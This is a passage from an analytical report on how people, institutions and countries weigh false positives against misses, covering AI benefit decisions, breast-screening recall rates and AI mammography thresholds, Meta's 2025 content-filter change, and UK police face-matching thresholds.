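Benefit claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the first study and 5.7 in the second. These gaps are small compared with the disagreement within the groups. For instance, British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants.

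The gap still matters to a government that relies on a national average, because an average that counts everyone equally mostly reflects people the system will never assess. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average was only about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants' average.

The third study suggests that claimants do not object more to wrongful rejections than non-claimants do, even though claimants are the ones who suffer them. It compared AI programs only with each other, so a general dislike of AI could not affect the choices. Claimants gave wrongful rejections about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and they gave speed about half as much weight. Raising wrongful rejections by 50% made claimants 58 percentage points less likely to choose a program and non-claimants 64 points less likely. Halving the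 wait made claimants 11 points more likely to choose a program and non-claimants 19 points more likely.

Claimants may care about something the researchers didn't vary, such as being able to explain their circumstances to a person. They don't seem to be looking for a right of appeal, because telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference.

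### Guessing what claimants want

Dong and colleagues asked some participants in each study to answer as a member of the other group would. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, slightly more than the real gap of 5.9 points between the groups. Non-claimants who imagined applying for benefits therefore answered much as other non-claimants did for themselves. American claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

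British participants could earn three pence for each guess that fell within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, so they allowed for only about a quarter of the real gap between the groups. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than a point. Non-claimants who knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim in future didn't guess noticeably better.

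Dong and colleagues conclude from this that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand claimants. The British results support that conclusion, but the third study is less clear. In that study, non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their interest in accuracy by 8 points, a larger error than non-claimants made about claimants' interest in accuracy. It is safer to conclude that officials should ask claimants directly about their preferences than that claimants are better at understanding the other group.

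The British participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it introduced each program. Among both claimants and non-claimants, extra wrongful rejections were more strongly linked to lost trust than slower decisions were.

### Choices that come from misjudging the odds

People can choose a system with many false alarms because they put little weight on them, or because they don't realise how many there will be. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much people in a laboratory would pay for warnings about a bad event whose probability they knew. A false positive here is a warning when the event doesn't happen.

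Suppose the event happens on 5 of every 100 occasions. A false positive rate that is 10 points higher produces 9.5 more false alarms, but sensitivity that is 10 points lower produces only 0.5 more misses. If the event happens on 95 occasions, these figures are reversed. The price someone offers should therefore depend mostly on false alarms when the event is rare and mostly on misses when it is common. But people didn't fully allow for the higher cost of false alarms when the event was rare, or of misses when it was common. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their skill with probabilities could fully explain this.

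Content filters and fraud detectors mostly look for rare things. A manager who picks a filter that flags thousands of harmless posts may seem to care far more about missing harmful posts than about flagging harmless ones, when she has only underestimated how many posts are harmless. Showing her the expected number of each type of error would test her values better than showing her the two error rates as percentages.

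Poor reasoning about evidence can also look like a moral position. Researchers call people *meritocrats* if they accept inequality that comes from merit but not from luck, *egalitarians* if they reject both kinds, and *libertarians* if they accept both. *Fairness and limited information* considers meritocrats who don't know why one person earned more than another. Those who ignore evidence that the higher earner worked harder will tend to divide the money equally, as an egalitarian would. Those who forget how often luck decides the outcome will tend to leave the money where it is, as a libertarian would. The paper concludes that such mistakes may explain people's acceptance of inequality as much as their views on fairness do.

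This is a reason to trust the compensation experiments more than surveys in which people must guess the odds. In the 2016 version, participants knew exactly how many workers had cheated.

### A high average or a protected minimum

Someone who isn't sure who deserves what also has to choose between keeping the average mistake small and limiting the worst one. Suppose either Anna or Ben did a job that pays $10, and there is a 75% chance it was Anna. Giving Anna all the money puts the whole $10 in the wrong hands one time in four, so the average mistake is $2.50 and the largest possible mistake is $10. Splitting the money evenly always puts $5 in the wrong hands, so the average and largest mistakes are both $5.

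*A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* uses this kind of choice to explain why a meritocrat might share money equally. The more someone dislikes large, unlikely mistakes compared with small, likely ones, the more they favour an equal split. In the example, a person who thinks a mistake twice as large is four times as bad would find the two rules equally good at 75%. So an equal split doesn't always mean someone believes in equality. Similarly, a buyer who chooses an AI system by its worst score may just want to avoid a disaster.

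In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested how people choose between averages and minimums. They gave groups of five students four rules for distributing income. One maximized the lowest income, as Rawls would, and another maximized the average, as Harsanyi would. The third maximized the average but guaranteed everyone a minimum income, and the fourth maximized the average but limited the gap between richest and poorest. The students had to agree on a rule before they knew which income each of them would get, and their pay depended on the result.

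Most groups chose the highest average income with a floor, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa later ran similar experiments in Poland, where the highest average with a floor was again the most popular choice.

That agreement does not cover how high the floor should be, which each group had to decide for itself. In the example of the ministry with five languages, a floor of 40 would let the ministry buy assistant A but a floor of 60 would not, so two countries could both favour a floor and still buy different assistants. A rule that combines an average with a minimum is also a natural compromise when five people have to agree, so the same students might have chosen differently on their own.

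The experiments also placed students behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, where caution about one's own income and concern for the poorest lead to the same choice. But officials who buy an AI assistant usually know which language they speak, and if the assistant handles it well, their only reason to want a floor is concern for other people.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices about inequality between others from more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Across the world, people's willingness to accept inequality depended much more on its source than on the cost of reducing it. People in different countries disagreed mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but many countries had substantial numbers of libertarians and egalitarians.

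In an earlier study, *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden gave Americans and Norwegians identical decisions and found a similar pattern. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians, but both gave about the same importance to efficiency, meaning the total amount of money available.

Summary rules such as the power mean or a tail average use only the size of the scores and sometimes the number of speakers, not the cause of a low score. If people think about AI systems as they think about income, they may want to know *why* an assistant does badly in language 5 before they decide how much the low score should count. A language might have a low score because its speakers publish little text online, or because the developer didn't bother to collect any. People who object only to some causes of inequality could treat these cases differently, even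 if the scores are identical. Almås and colleagues studied money, though, and people may not feel the same about test scores.

### Risk attitudes within and between countries

The Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, helps correct the impression that whole nations are cautious or bold, which readers can easily get from experiments in two countries. Falk and colleagues measured attitudes to risk, patience, trust and other traits among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. For risk, they asked people to choose between a certain payment and a hypothetical lottery, and to rate their own willingness to take risks.

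Average willingness to take risks differed between countries, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between individuals. Two people from the same country are therefore likely to differ almost as much as two picked at random from the whole sample. Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, since people don't answer such questions consistently, so country probably accounts for somewhat more than a tenth of the true variation, but it would still be a poor basis for guessing what any particular person thinks.

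Differences within a country can follow political lines. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Political polarization shapes how Americans face risks*, reports that Republican and Democratic voters evaluate risk differently. In the 2016 payment experiment, political orientation made more difference than nationality.

However, attitudes to risk are different from error weights, and a developer can't work out one from the other. Two equally cautious people might both refuse a lottery ticket but disagree about a bank's fraud filter. The one who fears theft would want the bank to block every doubtful payment, while the one who fears having her card refused at a hospital abroad would want it to block very few.

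## Breast screening: the same test at different operating points

Many countries screen women for breast cancer with the same kind of X-ray, the mammogram, and many programmes record their error rates, which makes breast screening the best-measured case of countries accepting different error rates. A positive here is a recall, which means calling a woman back for further tests. A false positive is the recall of a woman who has no cancer, which causes anxiety and expense and sometimes leads to a biopsy. A false negative is a cancer that radiologists miss. It is often found later as an *interval cancer*, one diagnosed before the woman's next screening is due.

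### More recalls but no more cancers

*Comparison of screening mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2003) compared two American programmes with the British one. Among women aged 50 to 54 at their first screen, the American programmes recalled 14.4% and 12.5% and the British one 7.6%, but all three found cancer at similar rates. The researchers projected that 40% to 50% of American women would have at least one false alarm in ten years of screening, compared with 15% in England, according to a news release from Smith-Bindman's university, UCSF (*US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies*).

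The gap between the United States and Denmark was wider. Jacobsen, O'Meara and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography*, used records of women aged 50 to 69 from 1996 to 2009. At first screens, the results were:

| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.6% | 91.8% | 16.8% |
| Copenhagen | 4.3% | 90.5% | 3.4% |
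| Funen | 3.1% | 92.5% | 2.1% |

The American false positive rate was about five times Copenhagen's and eight times Funen's. A different threshold alone can't explain the gap, because a lower threshold should also catch more cancers, and the Americans caught about the same share as the Danes. Compared with Funen, the American programme recalled 147 more of every 1,000 healthy women with no gain in sensitivity, so no weighting of false positives against false negatives could justify the extra recalls.

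Americans and Danes may still weigh the errors differently. American radiologists might mind misses more and also find it harder to tell cancers from harmless shadows, and the table can't separate those two effects.

A recall rate can also fall without any change in how radiologists weigh errors. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *DBT has lower recall rate in large U.S. study* that after American clinics adopted 3D mammography, their recall rate fell from 10% to 8.8%, while the number of cancers they found rose from 4.7 to 5.3 per 1,000 examinations. The most likely explanation is that the radiologists had a better test, not that they had started to mind false alarms more.

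### Recent recall rates

The comparisons with Britain and Denmark are old, and screening equipment has since changed, but American radiologists still recall more women than most European ones do. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives an American recall rate of about 10% to 12% per round and a usual target of 3% to 7% for organised European programmes. In England, screening units referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*. That is about 3.5% of the roughly 1.95 million women screened that year, a total implied by figures in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

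Radiologists recall a larger share of women at first screens than at later ones, partly because they have no earlier image for comparison. *Performance indicator 3*, from Australia's health statistics agency (AIHW), puts the country's 2023 recall rate at 10.6% for first screens and 3.8% for later ones. HSC Northern Ireland's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026) reports a rate of 5.1% for first screens in 2023–24. A country that has just invited a new age group has more first screens, so it may seem more tolerant of false alarms than it is.

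*Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening* (Jørgensen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2024) compares three programmes that are more alike. Denmark, Norway and Spain all screen women every two years and have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Danish and Norwegian data are from 2016 to 2019, and the Spanish data are from 2012 to 2015.

| | Denmark | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
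| Recall rate | 2.3% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 70.0% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 screens | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 screens | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Women who had a biopsy after recall | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Norway recalled more women than Denmark and found a larger share of cancers, which a lower threshold alone would produce. Spain recalled one and a half times as many women as Norway but did not find a larger share of cancers.

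A false alarm was also a milder experience in Spain. Nearly half of the recalled women there had only an ultrasound, and the share of screened women who had a biopsy was no higher than in Denmark. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is equally bad in both countries could reasonably accept more false alarms in Spain, because each one does less harm.

Danish sensitivity is 70% here but was about 90% in the older comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of follow-up. Jacobsen and colleagues followed women for one year, while Jørgensen and colleagues followed them for two and so counted more late-appearing cancers as misses. Before anyone can compare error weights, they have to decide whether to label a cancer that appears after 20 months as a miss or a new growth.

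### Why one country recalls more than another

Two people read each mammogram in Denmark, while in the United States usually only one radiologist does. In *Screening mammography*, a study of double reading in the Copenhagen area, the first reader had a sensitivity of 65.6% and raised 28.5 false alarms per 1,000 women. The consensus of two readers had a sensitivity of 72.0% and raised 23.5 false alarms per 1,000. Double reading reduced both missed cancers and false alarms, which a change of threshold can't do.

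Practice may help too. At the time of the 2003 comparison, quality standards required doctors to read at least 480 mammograms a year in the United States and 5,000 in Britain.

The time between screens also affects the results, because a cancer that has had longer to grow is easier to see. Many American women have a mammogram every year, while Denmark invites women every two years and Britain every three. At later screens, sensitivity was 82.3% in the United States, 88.9% in Copenhagen and 86.9% in Funen, but it was similar after Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted for the time since the last screen. But the interval can't explain the gap in recalls at first screens. If anything, frequent screening should lead to fewer recalls, since a missed cancer can be caught sooner at the next screen.

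Fear of lawsuits and the way clinics are paid could both lower the recall threshold in the United States, even if values there are no different. Smith-Bindman and colleagues speculated that American radiologists recall women over slight doubts because they fear malpractice suits for missed cancers. An American clinic can usually bill for follow-up tests, whereas a national programme pays for them from its own budget. Neither international comparison measured these effects.

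Official targets come closer to a public statement of values. The United Kingdom treats a recall rate below 9% at first screens as acceptable and below 7% as achievable, while the Dutch programme aims for less than 2.5% overall. But targets also depend on what officials know. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Netherlands used to recall only about 1% of women. After a 2005 simulation suggested that radiologists could find many more cancers with a limited increase in false alarms, they were advised to recall about 2%. The Dutch could have accepted that advice without changing how they weighed missed cancers against false alarms.

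Recall rates also vary widely within countries. Ridley's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* reports that they ranged from 1.64% to 8.42% within the British programme, and that lower rates went with more interval cancers. In one American practice, radiologists who recalled fewer than 10% of women found 3.3 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, and those who recalled 14% or more found 6.8, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography recall rates*. These differences look more like different operating points on the same curve than the gap between the United States and Denmark does, though the radiologists may have seen different patients.

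Researchers could isolate a difference in values by giving American and Danish radiologists the same mammograms and asking them to rate how suspicious each one looks. The ratings would show each radiologist's ROC curve. If the two groups had the same curve but recalled women at different points on it, then skill, equipment and patients could not explain the gap. The researchers would still have to rule out lawsuits, fees and targets, perhaps by asking the radiologists where they would set the threshold if none of these applied. The answers would show only how radiologists weigh the errors, so the researchers would have to ask the women separately how they weigh them.

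### A trade-off curve from the Netherlands

Van der Waal and colleagues traced this kind of curve for one country. From March to June 2019, 21 Dutch radiologists rated mammograms during their normal work by swiping along a scale on a tablet, from no suspicion to the highest suspicion. The researchers later matched 40,829 ratings with cancers diagnosed within two years to estimate what would have happened if the radiologists had drawn the line between normal and abnormal somewhere else.

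The radiologists called 2.26% of their readings abnormal. The last column below gives the number of false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed, or added for each additional cancer detected.

| Change in the rate of abnormal readings | Change in cancers found per 1,000 readings | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | −0.65 | 14 |
| 0.5 points lower | −0.27 | 18 |
| 0.5 points higher | +0.14 | 35 |
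| 1 point higher | +0.29 | 33 |

If radiologists called ten fewer readings in every 1,000 abnormal (one percentage point), they would miss 0.65 more cancers and avoid 9.35 false alarms, or about 14 false alarms avoided per cancer missed. If they called ten more abnormal, they would detect 0.29 more cancers and add 9.71 false alarms, or about 33 false alarms per extra cancer detected.

The current threshold is therefore better than a one-point move in either direction for someone with an error weight between about 14 and 33. Someone with a weight of 10 should want fewer recalls, and someone with a weight of 50 should want more. Under the threshold rule 1/(1 + w), a weight of 14 means recalling women with at least a 7% chance of cancer, and a weight of 33 lowers that minimum to 3%.

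The overall ratio of false alarms to cancers can mislead because it is much lower than the ratio for additional recalls. After double reading, the programme recalled 769 women in the study and found 210 cancers, or fewer than three false alarms per cancer. Someone willing to accept ten false alarms per cancer might conclude that the programme should recall more women, but the next recalls would produce about 33 false alarms for each cancer found.

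Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the Dutch threshold seems to optimise the trade-off because it lies where the curve bends sharply. That goes a little too far. The bend shows where extra recalls start to find fewer cancers, but not how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. They accept that the choice of target is ultimately a policy decision. Their estimates also cover individual readers' decisions before any consensus, so the trade-off for final recalls may differ somewhat.

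### Which threshold the AI gets

An AI that reads mammograms also needs a threshold for recalling women. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) tested one commercial system at several thresholds and compared it with 1,258 British readers. The test covered 1,200 breasts, of which 318 had cancer. The system's maker, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it.

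| | Cancers missed, out of 318 | False alarms, out of 882 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human reader | 40 | 184 | 87.5% |
| AI at the developer's threshold | 36 | 111 | 88.7% |
| AI at a threshold that matches human specificity | 25 | About 184 | 92.1% |

*Specificity* is 100% minus the false positive rate. Using the AI mainly reduced false alarms at the developer's threshold and reduced misses at the matched threshold, though this last difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Depending on the threshold it chose, a company could use the same software to promise either improvement.

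The lower threshold found 11 more cancers but raised about 73 more false alarms, fewer than seven for each extra cancer. However, over a quarter of the breasts in the test had cancer. If the error rates stayed the same in a population where 8 in 1,000 had it, there would be about 300 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. The real figure would probably be lower because the test used difficult cases, but a ratio from a test set with so many cancers can't be used to choose a threshold for a screening programme.

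The same threshold can also have different effects on different machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With a single threshold, it flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines, and its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens images and 65.7% on Philips images. Its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips cut the overall share of flagged images from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised overall sensitivity, but sensitivity on Philips images was still only 77.1%. Two regions that weigh errors the same way could therefore get very different error rates from the same product because their hospitals bought different equipment.

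Blum and colleagues chose these thresholds with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so it ranks thresholds the same way balanced accuracy does. With 130 cancers among the 22,673 mammograms, one miss therefore counted as much as 173 false alarms. This helps explain why the AI flagged 12.7% of mammograms even with separate thresholds, when the Swiss radiologists had recalled 3.1% of the women. A programme that weighed errors as the Dutch threshold implies would want the AI to flag far fewer mammograms.

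### Better than which radiologists?

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 92% and a false positive rate of 10% at first screens. It would make fewer errors of both kinds than the American radiologists in the older comparison, but more of both than the radiologists in Funen. Its developer and a Danish official could therefore give opposite but truthful answers about whether it was better than radiologists.

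Even within one programme, how well an AI compares with humans depends on whether it is measured against a single reader or double reading. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. First readers had a sensitivity of 63.7% and double reading had a sensitivity of 73.9%, with almost the same specificity. An AI with a sensitivity of 70% at that specificity would outperform the first reader but not double reading, which decides whom to recall.

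British and Norwegian results differ in the same way. When Taib and colleagues matched the AI to the specificity of British readers, its sensitivity was 4.6 percentage points higher than theirs. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports almost equal sensitivities after the same kind of match with Norwegian first readers, at 68.3% for the AI and 68.6% for the readers. The British readers may have been easier to beat because they were taking a test full of difficult cases, without the earlier images they would normally have.

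A statistical test can also build in an error weight. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that an AI in five British screening services found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader, and recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. That is about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, which most people would probably accept. But the study's test for "noninferior" specificity allowed a 5% margin, or roughly 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women. The first reader recalled only 55 women per 1,000, so an AI could have nearly doubled recalls and still passed the test.

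The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening, rather than only move the threshold, comes from a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers with no more false alarms is an improvement for anyone who wants to avoid misses, however heavily they weigh false alarms.

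The evidence that AI prevented later cancers is weaker. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Those extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had not changed. Some of the extra cancers detected might not have caused symptoms for years, so the gain in sensitivity may overstate how much harm the AI prevented.

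The trial also compared AI with Swedish double reading, which produces very few false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. An American clinic where a single radiologist recalls 10% of women can't assume it would get the same improvement, or that the Swedish threshold would suit it. The clinic would learn more from tests on its own mammograms, with results for a range of error weights as in a decision curve, than from the Swedish average.

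An AI that matches local radiologists on both error rates may miss cancer in different women. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, an AI set to match the first readers' specificity found 1,273 of 2,033 cancers in Denmark, and the first readers found 1,291. The AI found 117 of the interval cancers, compared with 39 for the readers, but about 100 fewer of the cancers that the programme had detected at screening. Some of that second gap was unavoidable, because the readers had helped determine which cancers the programme detected. A health service that compared only the totals would see almost no difference, but its choice between the AI and the readers would decide whether the first reading caught the cancer for many of these women.

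## Content filters and police face matching: who asked for which threshold

Radiologists seldom have to explain how many women they recall, so it is hard to infer their reasons from their recall rates. Meta and the British police, by contrast, have both changed a threshold in recent years and left a record of why. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided in January 2025 that its filters should remove fewer posts. British police chiefs made their face-matching software stricter in 2024, then reversed the decision a month later.

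### Meta accepts more misses

For a content filter, a false positive is the removal of a post that breaks no rule, and a miss is a post that breaks a rule and stays up.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in a video that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. They would look only for illegal content and serious violations, and Meta would wait for users to report the rest. He called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff". The American commentary *Meta's Announcement* (Truth on the Market, 2025) describes the decision as a choice between Type I errors (false positives) and Type II errors (false negatives).

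Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's own figures. "Prevalence" is Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules.

| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals that may have been mistakes | 1 to 2 in 10 (December) | Not given | No country stated |
| Number of mistakes | Not given | Half the earlier number | United States |
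| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | Facebook, no country stated |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% | Facebook, no country stated |

Only the halving is explicitly limited to the United States. The other figures presumably cover the whole world, so Meta's gains and losses are hard to compare. For example, if Americans accounted for a tenth of Facebook views, one extra bullying post per 10,000 views worldwide could mean ten extra per 10,000 in the United States. Meta attributes the rise in bullying to a spike in March, but says its work to reduce mistakes contributed to the rise in graphic content.

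Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, excluding its action against large-scale spam, so even at the lower estimate it was making at least 200,000 mistakes a day. But the estimate is an average over all removals, so we can't infer from it how Meta weighed wrongful removals against missed violations. The removals closest to the threshold could have been wrong far more often, as in Dutch breast screening.

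The number of mistakes can also halve without the filter becoming more accurate. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and the company then halves removals. If the share of mistakes stays the same, the filter makes 75 mistakes, but 425 more posts that break the rules stay up. Meta did remove less in many policy areas. It says it switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds, sometimes added further review, and used extra signals to make other filters more accurate. The extra signals could reduce mistakes without causing more misses. The halving is partly due to higher thresholds and perhaps partly due to better filters, but Meta doesn't say how much each step contributed.

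Meta changed some of its definitions of banned content at the same time. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), new hate speech rules took effect immediately worldwide, while other major changes began only in the United States. A post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a miss when it stays up, so prevalence could hold steady while users saw more posts that the old rules banned. The campaign group also warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. Meta's figures for the first three months don't show the surge that this might suggest, but they are self-reported and use the new definitions.

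Meta kept a stricter policy for teenagers. It still looks for bullying and hides it from them without waiting for a report. So a platform can weigh errors differently for different users, at least when deciding whether to show someone a post.

### Progress in one country, failure in another

American groups mostly discussed wrongful removals. NetChoice's *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* praised Meta, a member of the trade group, for reducing false positives. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission that automated systems had caused mistakes, some of which reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped the lighter restrictions would apply to everyone's speech, not only to speech on heated American political topics. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group based in London, agreed that Meta had removed too much legal speech but objected that the company was scaling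 back its filters instead of improving them.

The law gives platforms different reasons to worry about each error. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and from many over what they remove. A miss therefore seldom costs a platform much in court. In the European Union, a platform can become liable for an illegal post if it knows about the post and doesn't act quickly. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

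Some of the difference comes from how countries label the same content. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and lawful speech in the United States, so a filter that leaves it up makes an error under German law but not American law. Public opinion differs less than the law. Even in the United States, most respondents to the ten-country survey wanted platforms to remove a hateful post or suspend its author.

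European law pushes platforms to remove more, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also requires them to give users reasons for a removal and a way to challenge it. Most platforms must report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its "possible rate of error". The largest must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, so a reader could find the language the filters handle worst.

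The Act doesn't define the rate of error. For filter A in the opening example, it could be anything from 4% to 46%, depending on which errors the platform counts and what it divides them by. A platform could also count how many removals it reverses on appeal, but that would leave out wrongful removals that users don't appeal and harmful posts that nobody reports. A regulator who wants to know how a platform weighs misses against wrongful removals needs both counts, preferably for posts close to the threshold.

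### Five thresholds for a face search

British police use the Police National Database to identify people in photographs, such as stills from security cameras. Software compares each photograph with about 19 million pictures of people in custody. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A false positive is a possible match with the wrong person, and a miss is a failure to include the right person in the results.

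The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a Home Office-commissioned test of this software. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, in a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. In 3,513 searches the database contained another picture of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not. The false positive rate below is the share of those 3,914 searches that still returned somebody.

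| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The groups are based on the person in the photograph. A false match harms someone else, whose picture is in the database but who usually belongs to the same group.

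At the strictest threshold, the software made no false matches, but it found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White ones and 86.9% of Black ones, so police would miss Black suspects more often. At 0.85, the Black and White figures were almost equal, and the remaining differences in false matches were not statistically significant. That threshold seems a sensible compromise for pictures like the volunteers', which were generally good, but the laboratory warns that police may need a different one for pictures of a different quality.

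How unequal the software looks also depends on whether the groups' false match rates are compared by ratio or by difference. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about 100 times as often as searches for White women (9.9% against 0.1%). At 0.70, the ratio was less than five to one (71.6% against 14.9%). Someone who judged fairness by the ratio would prefer the lower threshold, even though it produces far more false matches for both groups and widens the gap between them from about 10 percentage points to 57.

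The table also shows roughly how many false matches each lower threshold adds for every extra correct one. Suppose half of 1,000 searches are for someone in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds eight more of the right people and adds about 12 false matches. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds two or three more and adds 52 false matches, or about 21 for each correct one. A force that preferred 0.80 to both 0.85 and 0.75 would therefore have an error weight between about 1.6 and 21. But the step from 0.85 to 0.80 adds about two false matches per extra correct one in searches for Black people and almost none in searches for White people. A single threshold thus implies different weights for different groups. The team at Facebook used its "prevalence at the threshold" to look for such differences.

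The photographs the police submit also matter. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these people, though they accounted for about 1% of the arrests in the calculation. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests.

### Who asked for the change, and who reversed it

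Wilding and Boffey used police documents to reconstruct the dispute in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained about getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its order the following month.

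According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit".

A possible match may be wrong, so these figures don't show how many suspects the police lost. Of every 1,000 searches, 420 stopped producing a lead. If 20 of those leads had been right and 400 wrong, forces that wanted them all back were accepting 20 false matches for each correct one, which implies that they gave a missed match at least 20 times the weight of a false one. If half had been right, a weight of 1 would be enough. In the laboratory test, even the strictest threshold lost just 8% of the correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But blurred pictures from security cameras probably get lower scores than the volunteers'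 photographs did, so a strict threshold could have lost the police many correct matches too.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Judging by the laboratory's table, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match.

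The main defence of a low threshold is that people check the results. A trained operator reviews each possible match, then an investigating officer does the same and looks for other evidence. If those checks work, a false match takes only a few minutes of police time, and it is reasonable to accept more false matches in order to miss fewer true ones. According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), speaking for the elected commissioners who oversee the police, attributed the lack of evidence of harm more to luck than to design in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since raised allegations that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after misidentifying them.

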